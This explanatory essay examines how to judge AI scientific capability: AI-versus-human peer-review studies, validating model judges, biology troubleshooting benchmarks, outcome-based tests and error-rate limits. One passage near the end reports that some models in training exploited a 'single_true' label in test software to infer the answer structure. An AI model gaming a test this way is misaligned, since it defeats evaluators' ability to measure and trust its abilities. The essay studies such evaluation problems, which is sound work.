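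The two-order rule can't remove a consistent bias toward AI writing, which GPT-5.5 might have even when the writing comes from another company's model. King and Worthington therefore had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and they also looked separately at pairs of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead in both checks. Style and length alone are thus unlikely to explain the result.

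A larger problem is that GPT-5.5 made its overall choices without seeing the papers, so it couldn't tell whether the reviews' criticisms were true. When King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the full manuscript, the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

They also checked individual claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. In the matched AI reviews, 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims (5.5%) found an error, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) in the human reviews. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so claims that could not be verified counted as not wrong. The check could therefore catch a reviewer who misread the manuscript, but could easily miss one who was wrong about the rest of the literature. It also gave no credit for outside knowledge, which is much of what a specialist offers.

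Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model. They chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgments (87%). If the judgments are independent, the 95% interval is about 70% to 95%, so the editors clearly preferred the AI reviews too. But they had not read the manuscripts either.

The editors' judgments support the overall result, but they can't show whether GPT-5.5 can identify a better human review. GPT-5.5 never consistently preferred a human review. If it chose the AI review in every pair the editors saw, it agreed with them 87% of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is therefore zero, much as in the second panel above. The informative judgments are the four in which editors preferred the human review, and GPT-5.5 agreed with none of them.

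Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, repeats several objections from other researchers. One is that a language model produced the areas on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against areas chosen by people. This could affect the results for separate areas, but GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews as a whole. Another objection is that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. This is more serious, because the study may have had no human judge who knew enough to catch a plausible but mistaken criticism. Erz also says that almost all the papers were quantitative, but still thinks that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

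### Two journal studies that disagree

King and Worthington cite two other 2026 studies, which reached opposite conclusions. One compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that the human reviewers made more detailed and varied points. The other, by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

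The other is by Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*. For 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, they compared 77 human reviews with 41 by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators who knew the source of each review rewrote them all in one format. Two editors who did not know the source then scored them from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged a total of 13.2 out of 14, and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues write that the AI reviews were significantly better on five qualities, but their table shows six with p-values below 0.05.

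An average of 13.2 out of 14 suggests a ceiling effect. Zancanaro and colleagues also did not measure how closely the two editors agreed, so we don't know whether another pair would have given similar scores.

They found that two human reviewers agreed on whether to reject a paper 80.0% of the time (kappa 0.54), while an AI and a human agreed 87.2% of the time (kappa 0.73). They take this as a sign that AI reviews are more consistent. But the figures come from only 40 and 78 paired comparisons, respectively. The kappas differ by 0.19, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

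The AI reviews' recommendations matched the journal's final decision for 67.5% of manuscripts, and the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 71.9%. The human reviewers had an advantage because the editors presumably read their reviews before deciding. The decisions are also a doubtful standard of quality, since all 40 manuscripts were eventually published, including the 20 that this journal rejected.

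The three studies differ in their models, their human reviewers and what they measured, so they don't directly contradict one another. The Harvard study has the strongest human baseline and the most checks, and is the best evidence that a recent model can write reviews that readers prefer. The *BMJ Open* study measured the range of points reviewers raised, and a polished AI review might still cover a narrower range than several human ones. The result was also much closer in the study of reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, where GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human one on about half of the papers. That study compared an older model with the best of several reviewers, but its judges were scientists who rated whether each criticism of the paper was correct.

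### Validating a model judge

Evaluators need to test a model judge on the kind of comparison it will make before relying on it. A judge that does well at comparing answers from two models, as in SciArena, may still be biased when one answer comes from a person. The following checks cover the problems described above.

1. Draw a random sample of the actual pairs and have matched specialists judge them blind. Give part of the sample to two specialists, because a model can't be expected to agree with specialists much more often than they agree with one another.
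2. Show the model judge every pair in both orders and report how often its verdict changes.
3. Use a judge that did not write any of the answers, and check whether it favours any system more than the specialists do.
4. Plant errors. Take a correct answer, change one statement so that it is plausible but false, and see whether the judge prefers the original. Giving the same pairs to the human judges shows whether they would have caught the error.
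5. Add padding to some answers and see whether the judge's verdict changes.
6. Use the specialists' verdicts to correct the final result.

For the last step, suppose a model judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers and prefers the AI answer in 70% of them, and specialists judge a random 200 of the same pairs.

| | Specialists prefer the model | Specialists prefer the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the model | 96 | 44 |
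| Judge prefers the expert | 14 | 46 |

The judge and the specialists agree on 142 of the 200 pairs, or 71%, and kappa is 0.40. But their disagreements mostly go one way. The judge prefers the model in 140 of these pairs (70%) and the specialists in only 110 (55%). The simplest correction is to subtract this 15-point difference from the judge's overall result:

70% − (70% − 55%) = 55%

The 95% interval for the corrected figure is about 48% to 62%, so the model may be no better than the experts. The specialists' 200 verdicts alone would have given practically the same interval, because the model judge disagreed with the specialists too often for its 1,000 verdicts to add much information.

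If the model judge had been more accurate, agreeing with the specialists on 190 of the 200 pairs and making five errors in each direction, the interval would have narrowed to about 51% to 59%. To get an interval that narrow without a model judge, specialists would have had to judge about 550 pairs instead of 200.

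## What the results show about scientific capability

A well-run preference test can show that judges prefer a model's answers to experts' answers. People often cite such a result as evidence for a stronger claim, such as that the model knows more biology than biologists do. Four claims are easily confused here, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Judges prefer the model's answer | A blind preference test |
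| The answer is better by the field's standards | Ratings by specialists on stated criteria, with reasonable agreement between them |
| The answer is correct | A check against something other than opinion, such as a measurement or a proof |
| The system can do the scientific work | Results of the work itself, such as experiments that succeed or theorems it has proved |

An answer can meet the field's standards and still be wrong. Suppose a chemist asks why a product separated from solution as an oil instead of forming crystals. An expert replies in one line, recommending a seed crystal. The model's answer lists a seed crystal, slower cooling and a different solvent, with a reason for each. Judges prefer the model's answer, and other chemists agree that it is good advice. But this sample still contains a little water, which stops the crystals from forming, and nothing on the model's list removes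 it. An answer that identified the water would have been right, but it wouldn't show that the model could have made the crystals. That requires someone at the bench to notice that the flask is wet and decide what to try when the first remedy fails.

A system might also plan excellent experiments but get low ratings because it describes them in terse notes that judges dislike.

### OpenAI's biology comparison

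OpenAI (2024) included several of these kinds of evidence in the system card for o1, the safety report released with the model. Today's models are far ahead of o1, but the card is still a good example because the preference test and the tests with answer keys seem to give conflicting results. OpenAI was assessing whether the model could help someone misuse biology, so the questions were sensitive, and only the method matters here.

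Forty-six biology experts made thousands of comparisons covering seven versions of OpenAI's models. In each comparison, one of them read a model's answer and an expert's answer to the same long-form question about laboratory work and said which was better on three qualities.

| Quality | What the judge decided | o1's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Which answer addresses the question more accurately | 75% |
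| Understanding | Which answer is easier to understand | 69% |
| Ease of execution | Which procedure would be easier to carry out in a lab | 80% |

These figures are for a version of o1 without the safety measures that make it refuse dangerous requests. The versions with those measures refused some kinds of question so consistently that OpenAI gave no overall win rate for them.

The human answers came from an earlier evaluation of GPT-4o, in which experts had internet access. For each comparison, OpenAI randomly picked one of the three highest-scoring expert answers and formatted it to reduce differences in style.

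The judges were specialist biologists who rated accuracy separately, so the 75% figure shows that they usually thought the model's answers were more accurate, not just that they preferred them. These ratings are still opinions based on reading the answers. For instance, the judges rated ease of execution without carrying out the procedures.

The card also gives results on three tests that have answer keys.

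| Test | Format | o1 models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answers | Below both expert figures | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
| BioLP-Bench | Short answers | 33–36% | Average 38.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Between the two expert figures | Median 57%, consensus 80% |

ProtocolQA Open-Ended is the most informative of these. Each of its 108 questions takes a published laboratory protocol, introduces a serious mistake, describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the expert scores. All the models, even the one that biologists preferred on accuracy three times out of four, scored below both the median expert and the expert consensus (presumably the score of the answers on which experts agreed).

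### Why the two results differ

The two tests used different questions. A long answer about how to carry out a procedure can earn credit for many correct points, and a model trained on the literature can supply a lot of them. Troubleshooting depends on finding one mistake, and an answer that misses it earns no credit, even if it lists sensible precautions.

The human baselines also differed. The preference test compared the model's answer with one person's answer at a time. OpenAI chose the human answer from the top three, which made the test harder for the model, but the top three may not have been very good. Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had reported that experts with internet access scored only 30–50% on its long-form biology questions. If the preference test used the same questions, the judges may often have been choosing between two flawed answers. The consensus score of 57% on ProtocolQA,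 by contrast, combines the knowledge of several experts.

The scoring method probably matters most when judging scientific capability from these results. In a preference test, raters choose the better answer, while grading against an answer key determines whether an answer is good enough. Consider a hypothetical ten-step procedure that works only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time and the expert 80%, independently of the other steps, the model's full procedure works about 35% of the time and the expert's about 11%. Raters could therefore prefer the model's answers even though most of them would fail.

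| | Model | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong steps | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that all ten steps are right | 0.9¹⁰ = 35% | 0.8¹⁰ = 11% |

Now suppose a perfect judge counts the wrong steps in both answers and prefers the one with fewer. The model has fewer wrong steps 62% of the time, and the two tie 21% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives the model a win rate of 73%, close to o1's 75% for accuracy. The model's procedure still fails about two times out of three, even though the model is better than the expert and the judge makes no mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the same reason for setting a high standard for individual steps: errors compound, so one unreliable step can limit a whole project.

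### What the critics said

The best-known criticism concerned the tests of o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had concluded from three multiple-choice tests that the model could not give novices much help with hands-on laboratory work. Critics replied that a test can rule out an ability only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. The multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA is arguably easier than real laboratory work, but o1-preview scored 81% on it. Experts who could search the web scored about 79%, a comparison that OpenAI left out.

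The open-ended questions in the o1 card are harder than multiple-choice ones because the model can't pick the right fix from a list, and OpenAI collected new expert scores for comparison. But a harder test is less useful for ruling out an ability, since a model could fail it and still be able to help a beginner. Scoring a little below the median expert isn't a clear failure either. Doing well on the preference test wouldn't establish that a model can help a beginner, because it might show that the model can write a better plan than an expert, but not that anyone could follow the plan successfully.

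Another objection is that tests meant to measure the same skill give different results. BioLP-Bench's developer pointed out that GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%, but scored 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-Bench. Guessing may explain some of this, since it raises low scores on multiple-choice questions and narrows the differences between models. The expert baselines aren't comparable either, because BioLP-Bench used graduate students to save money, while the original ProtocolQA used scientists with more training.

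### Troubleshooting tests in 2026

The tests have disagreed more sharply since then. In April 2026, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 shortly before its release. One of its tests has 322 questions on practical virology, many of them about experiments that have gone wrong, and another covers standard methods in molecular biology. GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who had taken either test. In June, OpenAI reported the same model's score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

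| Test | GPT-5.5 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology test | 52.0% | All scored lower |
| SecureBio's molecular biology test | 56.2% | All scored lower |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 37.3% | Median 42%, consensus 57% (from 2024) |

These rows don't reliably show whether the model troubleshoots better than any specialist tested, as the first two suggest, or worse than a typical one, as the last suggests. SecureBio's experts often answered only some of the questions, so they did not always take the same test as the model. OpenAI's 2026 card gives no expert scores, and the grading may have changed since 2024. With 108 questions, the margin of error around 37.3% is about 9 percentage points either way, so GPT-5.5 may be level with the median expert.

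Something about ProtocolQA Open-Ended may also be lowering the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation per question, scored 36.7%, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version with extra training in biology, scored 36.4%. For another test, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down protocols they had used themselves, changed them so that the exact text was not online, and then introduced realistic mistakes. The extra computation and training did raise scores on this test, from 44.1% for GPT-5.5 to 49.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 53.3% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Perhaps ProtocolQA's answer key accepts too few of the possible fixes, though the experts' consensus answers show that 57% is achievable.

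Later models have improved on some tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, describes the next version as highly capable, but with mixed changes in biology rather than a clear advance. At the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still listed both of the company's own troubleshooting tests.

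All these tests describe the failed experiment in words, with at most a picture added. The question writer has already chosen which details to mention, and that choice is often the hardest part of finding a fault. In November, OpenAI introduced a benchmark that leaves more of that choice to the model. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret the kind of raw experimental data that includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

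### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

A person can also answer questions about a science well without being able to do research in it. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, had spent about thirty years studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions about the field. One question was whether a laser detector could pick up a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. Nine researchers from the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist's. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins's.

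The test measured what Collins calls *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in a specialty's language. People can acquire it through years of conversation with the specialty's practitioners. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the specialty's work, such as designing a detector or analysing its data. Collins had interactional expertise but did not claim to have contributory expertise.

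A single case is enough to show that the two kinds of expertise can exist separately, though nine judges and one pair of contestants are far too few to show that sociologists in general can pass as physicists. The physicist in the test had both kinds and Collins had only one, yet the judges couldn't tell them apart, so a result like this can't show which kind of contestant produced the answers. Likewise, a model that passes may or may not be able to do the physics, and the evaluator needs a different test to find out.

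A good objection to drawing the line here is that much scientific work consists of answering questions in words. Scientists referee papers, assess grant proposals, advise students, explain their methods to colleagues and write reviews of the literature. Collins similarly argues that referees and the managers of large projects rely on interactional expertise when they deal with specialties that are not their own. A system like OpenScholar, which writes literature reviews that experts often preferred to their colleagues', is therefore doing part of a scientist's job and not just talking about it.

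It seems that a preference test can sometimes be direct evidence of scientific ability. If the task is to explain a method to a new student, a specialist who reads the explanation is observing the work itself. The evidence is indirect when the value of the answer depends on something the judge can't see. For example, advice about a failed experiment is useful only if the next experiment works.

### Tests against outcomes

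Evaluators can check some answers against what actually happened. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues turned experiments from papers published after March 2025 into 405 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question describes the set-up, the conditions and what the researchers measured, and asks for the result. Some questions are multiple choice, some ask for a written prediction, and some ask for a number, which counts as correct if it falls within a reasonable range. The models had finished training before the papers appeared, so they had to predict the results instead of remembering them.

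Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, averaged 25.3%. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The study shows why a preference test would be nearly useless here. Suppose a model predicts 25% of the results correctly and an expert 20%, independently of each other. On 60% of the questions (0.75 × 0.80), both are wrong and the judge is choosing between two false predictions. Even when one is right, the judge doesn't know the result and can only choose the prediction that sounds more plausible. A model that explained its guesses well could win most comparisons without predicting results any better than the expert.

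Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models and the experts whether each result was predictable at all without running the experiment.

| | Experts' accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | About 20% | 14–26% |
| Results they called unpredictable | About 5% | Little different from the rest |
| Results they called predictable | About 80% | About 20%, even when very confident |

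This difference matters more in practice than the overall scores. If every question belonged to one of the two groups, the experts must have called about one in five predictable, since 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. A laboratory could skip those experiments and use the experts' predictions, which would be right four times out of five. With a model of the same overall accuracy, it wouldn't know which experiments to skip, and a win rate wouldn't show this difference.

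OpenAI has since added tests of this kind. In one, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein and predicts the rest. OpenAI scores the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30. OpenAI treats 0.60 as a preliminary warning level, which it chose after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Because that level reflects opinions about what score would be worrying, rather than how well experts did on the test, the result doesn't show whether the model predicts better or worse than a biologist.

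Testing models on unpublished results avoids contamination, but such results are scarce. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public. If a model's best guess were right for 14 of the 21, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 45% to 83%, so its score would be consistent with guessing.

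Tests against outcomes can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to judges. OpenAI retired one in which the model had to find the single working protein among five candidates. The model wasn't supposed to know how many worked, but some versions still in training figured it out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". Another retired test scored the model's DNA designs using a different AI model's predictions. Nobody had tested the designs in a laboratory, so a high score might have meant only that they exploited the predicting model's mistakes.

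The best evidence that a system can do scientific work comes from having it do that work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes to the procedure, human scientists carried them out and reported the results, and GPT-5 used those results to suggest further changes. The gain in efficiency was measured, so it doesn't depend on whether a panel would have liked the suggestions. The experiment is evidence that GPT-5 can plan and interpret experiments, but not that it has laboratory skill, because people did all the physical work.

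In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported a similar check on proteins that its models had designed to attach to particular targets. Laboratory tests gave evidence of attachment for five targets. A biologist could have judged whether the designs looked sensible, but laboratory tests were needed to show whether they worked.

### How many good answers rule out a bad one

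A high win rate can also hide rare but serious errors. Suppose a model gives better advice than an expert on 49 questions out of 50, but its advice on the other question ruins a year's samples. Its win rate is still 98%, because that error counts as only one lost comparison.

Evaluators might therefore count serious errors separately and find none in 50 answers. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

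(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50 this gives p = 5.8%. A model that makes a serious error in about one answer in 17 would still make none in 5% of tests of 50 answers. When n is large, the formula is close to 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

| Answers checked, no serious errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
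| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A research institute that asked the model 1,000 questions a year could receive 58 seriously wrong answers if the error rate were at the limit in the second row. One error among the 50 would raise that limit to about 9%.

The table assumes that the judges notice every serious error. If they notice only half, they find errors at a rate of p/2, and the limit after 50 clean answers doubles to about 12%. Lay judges may miss far more than half. Evaluators who have tested their judges with planted errors can adjust the limit for the share missed.

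The limit applies only to questions like those in the test. Serious errors may occur mostly in unusual cases, such as those involving a rare strain or an old instrument, and a sample of 50 typical questions would probably not include these. Testing questions where errors are likely is often a more efficient way to find them, but the resulting error rate will be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

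Human experts make serious errors too. If an expert also gave 50 answers without a serious error, the expert's rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and the test couldn't show whether the model or the expert had the lower rate. To show that a model's rate is probably no higher than 1%, evaluators would need about 300 answers without a serious error. That is nearly three times as many questions as OpenScholar's experts answered, although evaluators can check the model's answers for errors without an expert answer to every question.

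### How a test can understate ability

So far the danger has been reading too much into a good result. A poor result can mislead just as badly.

A strict word limit or a strong human baseline can lower a model's win rate. For example, a model as good as the experts would win only 25% of comparisons with the best of three expert answers. OpenAI compared o1 with top-scoring human answers, which makes its 75% win rate more impressive as a relative result, whether or not its answers were correct.

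Refusals can distort a score in either direction. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on one of its tests and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%. Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions and gets 65% of the others right. It scores 42% (0.65 × 0.65) if refusals count as wrong and 65% if they are excluded. The 65% figure is a fair estimate of what the model knows only if the refused questions are about as difficult for it as the others, which they may not be. If the model had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 42%, with all the refused questions wrong, to 77%, with all of them right.

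| Share refused | Score with refusals as wrong | Score on answered questions | Possible score with no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 35% | 42% | 65% | 42% to 77% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 65% | 6.5% to 96.5% |

A model that refuses a task may still give part of the answer. When GPT-5.5 declined some of SecureBio's longer tasks, it often suggested a harmless alternative that contained much of the solution. To measure what the underlying model can do, companies can test a version without the refusal training, as OpenAI did with o1. Tests of the public version show what users will get.

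Most question tests also give the model a single attempt, but scientists rarely work that way. When GPT-5 improved the DNA procedure, it received the results of each round before suggesting the next. A model that gets 37% of troubleshooting questions right on the first attempt might find many more of the faults if it could propose a fix, receive the result and try again.

The judges' knowledge also limits what a preference test can measure. If a model's answer includes a correct claim that the judges don't know to be true, they may mark it as an error. Preference tests therefore reveal less about a model's ability the further it exceeds that of the available experts.

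Mathematics avoids this problem because a computer can check a proof. A proof in a language such as Lean spells out every step, and a program accepts it only if each step follows from the ones before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions the November announcement of a Lean proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers.

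Finding a proof is a mathematician's work, so a proof that passes Lean's checker shows that the result is correct and that the system, alone or with the people working with it, can do that work. This holds whether or not anyone prefers the proof to a human one. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they meant, but that is a much smaller job than checking the argument. They also decide which theorems are worth proving, though mathematicians agreed long ago that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.
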